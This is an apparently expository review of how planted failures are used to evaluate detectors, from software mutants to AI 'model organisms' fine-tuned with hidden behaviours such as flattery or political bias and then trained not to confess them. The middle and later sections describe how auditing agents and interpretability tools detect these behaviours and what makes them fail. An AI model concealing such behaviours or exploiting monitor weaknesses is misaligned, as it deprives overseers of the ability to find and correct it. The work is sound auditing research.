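An evaluator can compare two detectors on a class of planted failures without knowing how those failures relate to natural ones. Both detectors should examine the same cases and the same clean controls, because only the cases on which they disagree help show which is better. Suppose one detector finds 40 of 50 failures and the other finds 34. If the first caught six that the second missed, and the second caught none that the first missed, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 3% of the time. If the first caught eight that the second missed, and the second caught two that the first missed, that probability rises to about 11%. The recalls are the same in both scenarios, so evaluators should report the disagreements too.

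The comparison works for people as well as software. According to *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements*, the practical use of Mills's model is to check the performance of experts who examine code for security flaws. An employer who only wants to know whether a reviewer is paying attention does not need to assume that planted and real flaws are equally likely to be found.

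The same reasoning applies to one detector at two different times. Software teams rerun a fixed set of tests after every change to check that nothing has stopped working, which is called regression testing. A set of planted failures works well for this. If a monitor caught 40 of 50 planted failures last month and catches 30 of the same 50 after an update, the update has made it worse on those cases. A rise in the score is weaker evidence than a fall, because developers who see the same cases every month may fit the detector to them. New cases planted by the same method show whether the improvement is more general.

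Planted failures can also prove that a detector has a blind spot. A single failure that the detector misses on every run refutes the claim that it catches everything in the class, provided that the label is correct and the failure is visible in what the detector examines. If the detector misses all 50 planted failures of one kind, its recall on that kind is probably below 7%. People can act on this result without knowing how common such failures are in practice. For example, Manoj and colleagues' method compares values between papers, so it cannot find errors in materials with a single report, and checking those values requires another method.

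## Whether planted failures resemble natural ones

Evaluators who choose the detector that finds the larger share of planted failures usually expect it to do better on natural failures too. This depends on how the planted failures resemble natural ones. The two sets have the same mix if the same classes of failure occur in the same proportions, and they are equally difficult if a detector finds the same share of both. They give the same ranking if the detectors that do better on planted failures also do better on natural ones.

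Mills's estimate of hidden failures requires planted failures to be as hard to find as natural ones. Choosing between detectors requires only that they rank the same on both kinds of failure, which is easier to achieve. Suppose three detectors find 90%, 70% and 50% of the planted failures but only 40%, 25% and 10% of the natural ones. The planted scores greatly overstate how well each detector finds natural failures, but an evaluator who picks the detector with the highest planted score still gets the one that finds the most natural failures. The rankings can match even if no planted failure belongs to the same class as any natural one.

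Planted failures can be as hard to detect as natural ones on average and still lead an evaluator to choose the wrong detector. If one detector finds 80% of planted failures and 60% of natural ones, and another finds 60% of planted failures and 80% of natural ones, the average detection rate is 70% for both sets. But an evaluator who tests only on planted failures would pick the first detector, which finds fewer natural ones.

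### Errors that people planted in programs

Knight and Ammann (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Simple Methods for Seeding Program Errors*, tested the assumptions behind Mills's method. According to a later summary, *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, the experiment began with 17 independently written Pascal programs that did the same job. Planting one error at a time produced 408 faulty programs, an average of 24 per original. How hard an error was to detect was measured by mean time to failure, the average time a program runs before the error shows.

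Both the planted and the natural errors ranged from easy to extremely hard to find. The summary takes this as support for the assumption that the two kinds are about equally hard to find, but two sets can cover the same range of difficulty and have very different averages. Suppose a detector finds 90% of easy errors and 10% of hard ones. If 80% of the planted errors are easy and 80% of the natural ones are hard, its recall is 74% on the planted errors and 26% on the natural ones.

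The experiment also showed that some errors were harder to find than others of the same type. This limits the benefit of copying the natural mix of types, because planted errors of each type may still be easier to find than natural ones.

Occasionally, a planted error corrected a natural one. For example, if a loop stops one step too early, planting an extra step makes it work properly, but the evaluator still records the change as an error.

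### Errors that software plants by rule

Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared planted faults with real ones. Most of their planted faults were mutants, copies of a program that each contain one small change made by a fixed rule. Their software went through each program line by line and applied four kinds of change wherever it could:

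- replace a whole-number constant with 0, 1, −1 or a neighbouring number
- replace an operator with another of the same class, such as "plus" with "minus"
- reverse the condition of an "if" or "while" statement
- delete a statement

The study used eight programs written in C. One of them, Space, came from the European Space Agency and had 38 known natural faults, which its developers had corrected during testing and use. The other seven, the Siemens suite, were much smaller and had 132 faults between them. Ten people planted these by hand, mostly without seeing each other's work, and tried to make them as realistic as possible.

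The detectors in this experiment were test suites. Andrews and colleagues drew 5,000 random suites of 100 tests from each program's collection and recorded what share of the mutants and what share of the other faults each suite caught. The averages were as follows.

| Program | Origin of its faults | Mutants caught | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Natural | 75% | 77% |
| Replace | Planted by hand | 93% | 67% |
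| Printtokens | Planted by hand | 97% | 63% |
| Printtokens2 | Planted by hand | 99% | 93% |
| Schedule | Planted by hand | 96% | 66% |
| Schedule2 | Planted by hand | 96% | 63% |
| Tcas | Planted by hand | 90% | 79% |
| Totinfo | Planted by hand | 99% | 89% |

In the Space program, the mutants were almost exactly as hard to catch as the natural faults. In the other programs, test suites caught a smaller share of the hand-planted faults than of the mutants, by 6 to 34 percentage points. Andrews and colleagues conclude that mutants can stand in for real faults and that hand-planted faults make test suites look worse than they are.

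The first conclusion depends on a single program, as they acknowledge, and on how they treated mutants that no test in the collection caught. They assumed that these mutants behaved the same as the original program and left them out. Many such mutants do, but some may have contained faults too subtle for the tests, in which case the remaining mutants were easier to catch than the full set.

The second conclusion is less certain because the hand-planted faults had been filtered. The researchers who created the Siemens suite discarded more than half of the faults that ten people had planted, about 38% because too many tests caught them and another 18% because they were too hard to catch. An average test caught 14% of the natural faults in Space and only 3.5% of the Siemens faults, but the experiment cannot show how much of that gap comes from planting by hand and how much from the filtering.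 Program size may also contribute to the gap, because no program had both natural and hand-planted faults.

The filter does show that faults of the same type can differ in how hard they are to catch. The creators of the Siemens suite described many of its faults as simple mutations or missing code, the kinds of change the four rules make. Yet these faults were much harder to catch than the mutants. Andrews and colleagues point out that an evaluator who wants difficult mutants can filter them the same way, by dropping those that many tests catch.

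### Equal averages and unequal rankings

On Space, the detection rates for mutants and natural faults match closely only on average. Individual test suites caught between 53% and 97% of the natural faults, but between 65% and 82% of the mutants. A suite with an average score on mutants could therefore be among the best or the worst on natural faults.

Namin and Kakarla later repeated the experiment on Space with a different program for making mutants. They found only a weak correlation between a test suite's score on mutants and its score on natural faults, according to *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014).

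A weak correlation is unsurprising if the suites are random samples of equal size from one collection. Such suites are about equally good, so much of the difference between their scores is chance. With only 38 natural faults, each fault also moves a suite's score by 2.6 percentage points. This design could miss a strong correlation that would appear across suites of very different quality.

In *Using Mutation Analysis for Assessing and Comparing Testing Coverage Criteria*, Andrews, Briand and colleagues used more varied test suites on the same program, Space. They built each suite to reach a given level of coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests exercise. The suites again behaved much the same on mutants as on natural faults, under all four coverage measures. This makes the result more relevant to test suites that engineers design, although the natural faults still came only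 from Space.

They expect the result to vary from one workplace to another. They recommend that a team that reviews its code thoroughly before testing use only the hardest mutants, because the remaining faults will be hard ones. The harder the faults, the more a team gained by raising coverage from high to very high. A team that tests with easy mutants might therefore stop too early, even if it only wants to compare levels of coverage and not to estimate natural recall.

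### How many real faults have a matching mutant

Just and colleagues worked with much more material: 357 natural faults from five Java programs with 321,000 lines of code, and 230,000 mutants. They knew of only three earlier studies of the question. One had 12 natural faults, and the other two used the same 38 faults in Space.

For each fault, Just and colleagues built pairs of test suites from the developers' tests. The suites in a pair differed by one test, which exposed the fault. They then checked whether the suite with that test also caught more mutants. If it did, they called the fault coupled to those mutants, meaning that a tester trying to catch the mutants would have had a reason to write a test that also catches the fault.

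By this measure, 262 of the 357 faults (73%) were coupled to at least one mutant. But an extra test can catch more mutants merely because it runs code that no earlier test reached. The suite with the extra test caught more mutants in 94% of the pairs where that test increased coverage and in 59% of the pairs where it did not. In the pairs without added coverage, the extra test usually caught three additional mutants or fewer.

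Just and colleagues examined the other 95 faults by hand. For 25 of them, such as a call that passed the right values in the wrong order, a stronger version of an existing rule would have produced a suitable mutant. Another seven needed new rules. They could see no rule that would work for the remaining 63. In 37 of these, the programmer had chosen a wrong or incomplete algorithm, and the repair was to rewrite it. Seven others consisted of extra code that should not have been there. These are hard to imitate because a rule would have to generate a plausible special case that a programmer might have added by mistake.

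About one natural fault in six has no counterpart among the mutants, so the mutants do not match the natural mix. This matters to teams that shorten a test suite by deleting any test whose removal leaves the mutant score unchanged. They could delete the tests that exposed 95 of the 357 faults.

The evidence on ranking is more favourable. Just and colleagues used three programs that write tests automatically to produce 35,141 further test suites. For 194 of the faults, at least one suite caught the fault and at least one missed it. Just and colleagues compared the suites that caught each fault with those that missed it, counting only mutants in code that both suites in a comparison had run. For 182 of these faults, the suites that caught the fault had significantly higher mutant scores.

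The mutant score is a less reliable guide for comparing a single pair of suites. When one suite caught a fault and the other missed it, the one that caught it had the higher mutant score about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure counts ties as half and weights the five programs by their number of faults. The averages for individual programs ranged from 66% to 81%. A higher mutant score is therefore decent but imperfect evidence that a suite is better at catching a given natural fault.

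Even this figure depends on knowing where the faults were, which an evaluator normally would not. Just and colleagues planted mutants only in the parts of the program that developers had changed to repair the fault, because mutants elsewhere would have obscured the differences. They also directed the test-writing programs to those parts. An evaluator looking for unknown faults can't target mutants this way, and mutants spread over the whole program may predict less well.

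### Natural failures that someone has already found

Any comparison of planted and natural failures needs natural failures that somebody has identified, and these may be easier to find than the rest. Just and colleagues started with 1,179 changes that developers had marked as repairs. They kept a fault only if they could get the old version running, an existing test exposed the fault, and they could separate the repair from other changes. The resulting sample of 357 faults excluded any that nobody had noticed or that no test had reproduced.

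Planted failures can look more realistic than they are when evaluators compare them only with natural failures that have already been found. Suppose a program has 60 easy natural failures and 40 hard ones, and earlier reviewers found 48 of the easy ones and four of the hard ones. A new detector finds 80% of easy failures and 10% of hard ones, independently of what the reviewers found. Its expected recall is about 75% on the 52 known failures, but 52% on all 100. If the detector also finds 75% of the planted failures, they will seem as difficult as natural ones, although they are much easier than natural failures as a whole.

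Researchers sometimes correct for this by discarding easy faults. In an earlier study of Space that Andrews and colleagues describe, Frankl and Iakounenko had 33 natural faults but used only the 11 that made the program fail on fewer than 1.5% of tests. They reasoned that a team would have removed the others before measuring coverage. This selection better represents the faults left late in testing, but it still includes only faults that someone found.

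### AI agents that trace faulty data

The software studies used test suites as detectors. Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027), in *DataTrace*, made a similar comparison with AI agents that investigate faults in data pipelines, which are chains of tables and queries that turn raw records into reports. In their main example, a dashboard shows revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because a table several steps earlier contains the previous day's exchange rates. The agent sees the wrong figure, inspects tables, code and logs, and names the table or other object that caused the problem.

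The planted faults come from a library of 21 kinds, including missing values, duplicate records, wrong links between tables and renamed columns. For natural faults, Kwok and colleagues searched public code repositories for repairs where the problem appears in the version before the repair and is gone in the next.

The two comparisons used different models. In the first, three OpenAI models each tried ten natural incidents twice. In the second, three newer models each tried 40 natural incidents once, though GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 39. The table shows how often each model named the right object.

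| Comparison | Model | Planted faults | Natural faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-5 | 43% | 70% |
| First | GPT-5 mini | 19% | 45% |
| First | GPT-4o mini | 11% | 10% |
| Second | GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% | 97% |
| Second | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41% | 5% |
| Second | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 0% |

The models ranked in the same order on planted and natural faults in both comparisons, even though the mix of faults was completely different. In the first comparison, Kwok and colleagues measured the difference in mix by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets' shares of each class. It is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for sets with no class in common. The distance was 1 for the kind of fault. Almost all the natural faults were queries whose logic did not match what the user wanted, whereas the planted ones were mostly structural. The natural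 faults also tended to produce a wrong number without an error message, while many of the planted ones produced errors.

Planted and natural faults also differed in difficulty. The natural faults were easier than the planted ones for GPT-5.6 Sol but far harder for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Difficulty here depends on the model as well as the fault, so no single correction can turn planted scores into natural ones. For example, raising DeepSeek's planted score because GPT-5.6 Sol had higher recall on natural faults would make it a worse estimate of DeepSeek's natural recall. The DeepSeek comparison exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because its planted faults came from a wider range of databases than its natural ones.

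The agreement in ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. Three models can finish in six possible orders, so two unrelated rankings would agree one time in six. Kwok and colleagues themselves say that three models are too few. Most people familiar with the models would also have predicted the actual order without any planted faults: GPT-5 first, its smaller version second, and the older GPT-4o mini last.

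Some of the rankings are uncertain because there were few natural incidents. GPT-5 succeeded in 14 of its 20 attempts on natural incidents and GPT-5 mini in nine. Even if all the attempts were independent, two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 20% of the time. In the second comparison, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved two natural incidents and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved none, which is too small a difference to rank them. That comparison gives strong evidence only that GPT-5.6 Sol is better than the other two on both kinds of fault.

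The newer models were also far apart on planted faults, ranking first, fifth and seventh among the seven commercial models that Kwok and colleagues tested. A more demanding test would use models with similar planted scores, since evaluators most need help telling those apart. But the planted ranking of such models is itself uncertain. When Kwok and colleagues allowed for differences between databases, they could distinguish broad bands of ability but not models ranked next to each other.

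The instructions also told these agents that the pipeline contained a fault and asked them to find its source, so they did not have to detect that something was wrong. A model that is good at tracing a known fault may be poor at noticing an unannounced one, or may raise constant alarms on healthy pipelines. The results therefore support ranking the models on how well they trace known faults, but not on how well they monitor pipelines, and they provide no measure of false alarms.

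### When a different mix changes the ranking

The mix of failure classes affects which of two detectors does better overall if each is better on some classes, but not if one is better on every class.

In DataTrace, an evaluator who chose the mix of planted faults for convenience could change which model scored higher. Kwok and colleagues gave full credit when a model named the right object and had inspected at least half of the evidence leading to it. On duplicate records, Claude Sonnet 5 earned full credit in 85% of attempts and GLM-5.2 in 23%. On faults in which a pipeline failed to enforce a rule that values must be unique, Claude Sonnet 5 earned full credit in 50% of attempts and GLM-5.2 in 100%. If a planted set contained only these two classes, Claude Sonnet 5 would score higher when duplicate records made up more than about 45% of the faults, and GLM-5.2 would score higher below that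 share. That threshold is uncertain because the second class has only a few cases.

Gemini 3.5 Flash ranked last overall but had the highest score of the seven models on renamed columns, 15% against 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is small and may be chance. All seven models do badly on renamed columns, so a test set made up mostly of them would give almost no information about which model is best.

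When a planted set has the wrong mix of failures, evaluators often reweight its classes to match the natural proportions. This works if the set has examples of each natural class and they are about as hard as natural ones. It cannot work for the natural incidents in DataTrace, because no planted class corresponds to them. Reweighting by another feature, such as whether the fault produces an error message, doesn't help much. Across the seven models, the success rate on planted faults was 54% with an error message and 36% without one. Since most natural faults produce no message, this suggests somewhat lower scores on natural faults than on planted ones. But GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on natural faults, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did far worse than the adjustment would predict.

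### Errors in text and the labels that mark them

Comparisons are harder to interpret when the failures are hallucinations, which are statements by a language model that its sources do not support or that contradict known facts. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, sort hallucination detection benchmarks by how the hallucinations arose. Natural benchmarks contain hallucinations from ordinary model output, semi-natural ones contain hallucinations that arose under conditions researchers chose as likely to produce them, and synthetic ones contain hallucinations that researchers constructed.

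Semi-natural benchmarks are a compromise between planted and natural failures. For example, an evaluator might remove the one document that answers a question and then ask a model the question anyway. If the model invents an answer, the error is in its own words, so it may resemble a natural error more closely than a sentence the evaluator altered. But the model might instead decline to answer or already know the answer, so the evaluator must check each response and cannot label it a failure just because the document is missing.

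Belikova and Rykov argue that a detector's score reflects both the detector and the benchmark. They argue that scores from two benchmarks are comparable only if both benchmarks define hallucination the same way, evaluate the same unit of text, use compatible labels and score answers the same way. Benchmarks of planted and natural errors often differ in all of these respects, so a detector's lower score on natural errors does not show that they are harder to detect.

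An evaluator who plants an error by changing a date in a paragraph knows exactly which characters are wrong. In natural text, people have to mark the error, and they may disagree about whether to mark one word, the phrase or the whole sentence. Belikova and Rykov measured this disagreement on 154 English examples from Mu-SHROOM, a benchmark that keeps each annotator's marks separately. They treated one annotator's marks as a detector's output and scored them against the text that most of the other annotators had marked.

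The average F1 was 0.29 when a mark counted only if its boundaries were identical, and 0.65 when the score depended on how many characters overlapped. Under the strict rule, a detector as good as a typical human annotator would therefore score about 0.29 on this natural text, while a good detector could score close to 1 on planted errors with known boundaries. The labels would produce this gap even if planted and natural errors were equally easy to notice.

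The choice of reference also affects the scores. Belikova and Rykov scored the same human marks against all the text that any of the other annotators had marked, instead of the majority's choice. The strict score fell from 0.29 to 0.07, but the score under their own rule, which accepts any mark that lies wholly inside the reference, rose from 0.41 to 0.75.

An evaluator can avoid much of this trouble by asking a simpler question about both sets, such as whether a response contains any error. People still have to judge the natural cases, and they may miss some errors or see errors that aren't there, but disagreement about boundaries no longer affects the score.

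### What the evidence supports for each kind of detector

There is good evidence that test suites ranking higher on mutants also rank higher on natural faults, at least when the suites differ clearly in quality and the mutants are in the same part of the program as the fault. The evidence that mutants are as hard to detect as natural faults comes from one program with 38 faults, and it doesn't cover faults planted by hand. Planted faults have a different mix of types from natural ones, because many natural faults come from a wrong idea of what the program should do, which small edits rarely imitate.

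For AI agents that trace known faults, the evidence suggests that planted and natural faults rank models of very different ability in the same order, but differ in their mix of types and in difficulty. It doesn't establish whether planted faults can distinguish between models of similar ability.

Applying either result to monitors, probes or models that act as judges would require a new comparison. A test suite runs the program, so it can catch a fault, planted or natural, only through its effect on the program's behaviour. A detector that reads text or a model's internal activity can also respond to signs of the planting itself, which natural failures lack.

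The software results also leave out the false-alarm rate. Just and colleagues removed any automatically generated test that failed on the correct version of a program, so the suites they compared raised no false alarms on that version. Most detectors of failures in AI systems do raise false alarms, and a detector that catches more planted failures than another may still be worse to use if it flags more clean cases.

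An evaluator can check the ranking directly by running the same detectors on natural failures, but a proper check takes many more cases than the AI study had. Suppose that 20% of natural failures are caught only by the better of two detectors, and 10% only by the other. The evaluator then needs about 230 natural failures to have an 80% chance of confirming the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The comparison will still be unfair if the detectors helped find those failures, because each detector has an advantage on the ones it found.

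## When the detector picks up the planting and not the failure

Planting a failure usually changes more than the evaluator intended. Someone who inserts a false sentence into a report may write it in a different style from the rest, and a detector that responds to changes of style will flag the report without checking any facts. Such a side effect is an artefact if it is more common in planted cases than in clean controls, but no more common in natural failures of the same class than in failure-free cases. A detector can use an artefact to find planted failures during the test, but the artefact won't help it find natural failures afterwards.

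Suppose a detector recognises the failure itself with probability r and reacts to the artefact with probability a, and the two are independent. It misses a planted failure only when it misses both, so its planted recall is

D = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − a)

With r = 0.3 and a = 0.8, the detector finds 86% of planted failures but only 30% of natural ones. Even with r = 0, it finds 80% of planted failures. This problem doesn't show up in the false-alarm rate, because untouched controls don't have the artefact.

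When evaluators plant a failure by editing text, they can often make a similar edit to the control. Sanayei and colleagues, for example, paired an added false sentence with an added true one. A matching control is much harder to make for a model organism, an AI model deliberately trained to show an undesired behaviour, because the training may also change much else in the model.

### Traces of narrow training

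Researchers usually make a model organism by fine-tuning a finished model on a large amount of text about one thing. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 model organisms with the models they came from. As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). Minder and colleagues ran both versions of each model on 10,000 passages unrelated to the planted behaviour, then averaged the difference between the two versions' activations at the first five tokens.

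They interpreted this average difference using two techniques, Patchscope and steering. Patchscope translates the difference into the tokens it most resembles. For a model with false beliefs about baking cakes, these included "culinary" and the Korean words for "art" and "science". Steering adds the difference to the model's activations while the model answers a question. One model had learned a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. When steered, it answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by writing about cats.

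Minder and colleagues gave these results to an AI agent, let it send each model five prompts, and asked it what the fine-tuning had been about. It identified the broad subject for 91% of the model organisms, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 prompts but not the results. This standard was low, since for a model with false beliefs the agent only had to name the topic. On a stricter standard that required specific details, the agent with the results succeeded 30% of the time and the agent without them 1%.

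The proposed explanation is overfitting. All the training examples share a theme, so a model can predict them better by representing that theme constantly, even where it is irrelevant. To test this, Minder and colleagues took three fine-tuned models and replaced the part of their activations that carried the trace with the original model's values. All three became worse at predicting the fine-tuning text. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, and the result for the third was inconclusive. Broad training on chat data left little or no trace.

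Whether this trace is an artefact depends on which natural failures the evaluator wants to catch. For failures that arise during broad training, it probably is. But if a company fine-tunes a model on a narrow collection of bad financial advice without noticing how bad it is, the resulting failure is natural and would probably leave the same kind of trace, so a detector that looks for such traces would be useful.

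### The same behaviours planted in two ways

One way to look for artefacts is to plant the same behaviour by different methods and see whether the detector's score changes. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) did this with 14 behaviours, including flattering the user, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic. Its main models are all versions of Llama 3.3 70B.

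They planted the behaviour in half of the models using 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. For the other half, they used 40,000 invented documents about evaluators who observed the behaviour in a fictional AI model called PRISM-4. In the tests, they told every model in its instructions that it was PRISM-4.

Many of the models confessed when asked about their behaviour, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them further not to. The weaker form of training taught them to imitate replies with the confessions removed. The stronger form also penalised replies that confessed. Two planting methods and two forms of secrecy training gave four versions of each behaviour, for a total of 56 models.

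The detector was an AI agent that questioned a model and then submitted ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. The agent worked in 13 configurations, one with chat alone and 12 with an additional tool, and examined each model 16 times in each configuration.

In the best tool, scaffolded text completion, a second AI model writes the openings of many different texts, and the model under investigation continues them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. The agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs with this tool and 35.5% with chat alone. When it used the tool on the document-trained models, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the weaker secrecy training and 82.6% after the stronger. The four groups are the same size, so its success rate with the tool on the demonstration-trained models must have averaged about 31%.

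The likely reason is that models trained on documents about PRISM-4 sometimes write more such documents. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from Arcadia Alignment, examined smaller document-trained models that Sheshadri and colleagues had also released. When the instructions did not mention PRISM-4, 15.2% of 18,584 completions referred to it or its fictional maker. In a sample of 300 of these, 41% had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those presented the hidden behaviour as a documented fact. For example, when asked what had inspired an author to write a book, the flattery model described PRISM-4's habit of offering personal praise.

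Together, these figures suggest that about 3% of completions gave away the behaviour for no reason. A single call to the scaffolded tool can return 100 completions, so an agent might see about three that do this. One of AuditBench's creators replied that the main results came from the larger models, and that an unusual chat format probably explained the broken reasoning that Arcadia Alignment had also found in the smaller ones. The creator did not address the leaked documents, and the success of text completion on the larger models suggests that those models leak too.

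An agent that finds a leaked passage describing the planted failure has read the evaluator's own description of it. A model that learned to flatter because users rewarded flattery would have no such description to leak.

Artefacts may not explain the whole gap between the two planting methods. The document-trained models also confessed more readily, even after secrecy training. Sheshadri and colleagues did not equalise how strongly the models showed their behaviours, and they developed the tools on 12 of the 56 models. All 12 had received the weaker secrecy training, so the tools may work better on those models.

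Sheshadri and colleagues found another artefact in their first version of the models. In about 20% of 11,060 transcripts, the model continued past its answer and invented the user's next message. All but five of these 2,240 transcripts came from models with the stronger secrecy training. This happened because of a bug in the training data. In an average of 11.2% of the training pairs, the text the model was supposed to learn from was a user's message. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments. In the worst-affected model, the rate of invented messages fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were misclassifications.

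A detector that only had to detect whether someone had tampered with a model could have relied on those stray messages, but they were less useful to an agent that had to name the behaviour. Requiring a detector to describe the failure therefore gives some protection against artefacts, but none against a leaked document that describes the failure.

### Equal behaviour, unequal detection

A behaviour may also be easier to detect in one model than in another just because the first model shows it more often. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this. They planted three harmless quirks in two small language models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts.

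Their suite has 61 models made with seven training methods. Six of the methods fine-tune a finished model on demonstrations, documents or preference pairs (two answers to one question, with one marked as better). Each of the six is used both with and without an equal amount of unrelated text. The seventh, integrated training, repeats the preference stage of the model's original training with quirk-related data included, so the model learns the quirk along with everything else.

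Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the amount and intensity of training until the versions of a quirk appeared about equally often on prompts that should trigger it. On new prompts, nearly all versions appeared at rates within six percentage points of the integrated version's. The quirks appeared in 0.14% of answers to unrelated prompts on average, and 1.0% at most.

They then tried four interpretability methods, which look for the quirk in a model's activations. Activation oracles are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. The logit lens converts activations directly into tokens, and the Jacobian lens does the same but corrects for differences between layers. The fourth method was steering. Each method's results varied widely across versions of the same quirk.

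Szablewski and colleagues also made 96 distilled copies, in which a fresh model of the other make learned the quirk from a model organism's answers. These were much harder for the activation oracles:

| Model organisms | Oracle accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained directly, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Trained directly, integrated method only | 10.8% |
| Copied from demonstration-trained models | 28.9% |
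| Copied from document-trained models | 21.7% |
| Copied from preference-trained models | 5.6% |

The versions were matched, so a detector cannot have done better on some only because they produced the quirk much more often when triggered. Chance in training probably does not explain the difference either. When Szablewski and colleagues retrained the cake models with the data in different orders, most scores barely changed, although the cake quirk was so hard to detect that the scores had little room to vary.

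But matching is based on how many answers contain the quirk, not how prominent it is in each. One model may mention submarines in passing while another discusses them for a whole paragraph. The 10,000 conversations that supplied activations for steering and the two lenses could also include trigger topics, such as food. Some of the signal may therefore have come from the quirk itself, which a good detector should pick up.

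Matching also cannot establish which version is most like a natural failure. Integrated training most closely imitates a quirk that arises during preference training, and in almost every comparison among the directly trained models, activation oracles and steering did worst or nearly worst on it. A quirk acquired at an earlier stage might be even harder to find, as Szablewski and colleagues expect, but they did not test this.

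### Damage that hides the behaviour

Two models can show a quirk equally often while one of them is in much worse condition. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, give an example from Szablewski and colleagues' suite. Two cake models showed the quirk about 71% of the time, but one gave normal answers to ordinary questions and the other kept repeating itself. Wang and colleagues propose that evaluators check three properties of a model organism:

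- Installation: the behaviour appears when its trigger is present and stays away when it is absent.
- Preserved capability: the model retains the original model's knowledge and quality of conversation.
- Naturalness: another AI model cannot tell its written reasoning from the original model's, and its activations on unrelated text don't reveal the subject of the training.

Wang and colleagues first applied these checks to 80 models from an earlier suite, Pando. Pando's developers had trained the models to apply a hidden rule, such as one for deciding when to buy a car, and to answer only "yes" or "no". The models had 86% of the original model's score for conversation and 47% of its score for natural reasoning. Wang and colleagues retrained them with preference pairs, which improved both scores. The logit lens became more useful for discovering the rule mainly in the models whose knowledge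 and conversation had improved the most.

The pattern was similar in 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models. The logit lens tended to reveal more about a model's quirk when the model did better on a test of general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Damage from training may therefore have made the quirk harder to find. One possible reason is that the logit lens reads activations through the model's own vocabulary, which may work less well when training has disrupted how the model produces words.

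But the relationship varied. Wang and colleagues also trained 163 models to give biased answers to medical questions. For racial bias, the Jacobian lens revealed more of the bias in models with better medical accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49. For gender bias, it revealed less in models that conversed better, with a correlation of −0.40. Wang and colleagues point out that these are only correlations. The training method could affect both a model's general ability and how visible its bias is, without one causing the other.

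Leaked training text makes a planted behaviour easier to find, while damage can make it harder. An evaluator who doesn't know which effect is larger can't assume that recall on planted failures is an upper or lower limit on recall on natural ones.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. *Three types of model organism* distinguishes worst-case organisms, which should be at least as hard to deal with as the real problem, from constructed ones, which should behave like it. A worst-case organism may be unrealistic in ways that make detection harder, but a trace of the planting that the detector can pick up makes detection easier and defeats the organism's purpose. For a constructed organism, it is a problem if the planting makes detection either harder or easier.

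### Remedies and what they cost

Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated text as possible into the training data. They tried this with 40,000 documents about a false fact. Adding one part web text to ten parts documents greatly weakened the traces, and with equal parts their agent could no longer reliably identify even the topic. But the models also learned the false facts less well, and for one model the decline was marked. Weaker planting may therefore explain part of the drop in detection.

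Szablewski and colleagues removed that explanation by keeping the strength of the quirk constant, and found no consistent benefit from mixing. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing lowered accuracy substantially in two, raised it substantially in two and made little difference in four.

Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data unless there is another reason to do so. In all six of their comparisons, mixing made the model's written reasoning easier to tell from the original model's. After mixing with one chat dataset, 11.1% of the written reasoning contained bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. The activations of their unmixed models already showed almost no trace of the training, so mixing had nothing to fix. Evaluators should therefore measure the trace before deciding to dilute it, and check the behaviour and the model's style afterwards.

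Integrated training addresses the cause of the problem, because the model never goes through a separate stage devoted to one theme. It requires access to the original training data and enough computing power to repeat a whole training stage, which rules it out for most models. Distilled copies take much less computing power, and quirks in the copies made from preference-trained models were about as hard for activation oracles to detect as those in the integrated models. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that a copy learns the quirk from its teacher's ordinary answers and so is never trained on the unnatural text used to plant it. But a copy whose quirk is hard to detect isn't necessarily realistic, since few natural failures arise from one model imitating another's planted quirk.

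Another remedy is to undo part of the fine-tuning by merging the model organism with the original model:

merged weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × fine-tuned weights

With q = 1 the organism is unchanged, and with q = 0 it is the original model. For one organism with a bias about patients' age, Wang and colleagues could lower q to 0.8 without weakening the bias. At 0.6 and below, the bias was too weak for the organism to count as successfully trained. General ability and naturalness improved as q fell. Merging requires no further training, but the evaluator has to find a suitable q for each organism.

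It also brings the organism closer to the original model on the same measures used to judge how natural it is. Wang and colleagues warn that developers could over-optimise for those measures. A model with a natural failure may not resemble its predecessor so closely, because the process that caused the failure may have changed other things too.

None of these methods is known to produce realistic failures, so there is reason to plant each behaviour in several ways. AuditBench's four versions of each behaviour showed that one tool's 58.0% success rate was an average of very different results. Planting several versions requires more training and many more test runs. AuditBench ran its agent 11,648 times, with 16 repetitions for each combination of 56 models and 13 configurations. Even then, the spread of results indicates only how much the planting method matters, and the score on natural failures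 may lie outside that spread.

### Controls that went through the same process

A sham-treated control goes through the same training as the model organism but does not acquire the failure. It is similar to the sham surgery that medical researchers sometimes use to test an operation, in which the surgeon makes an incision but leaves out the treatment. If the detector flags the control as often as the model organism, it is responding to the training.

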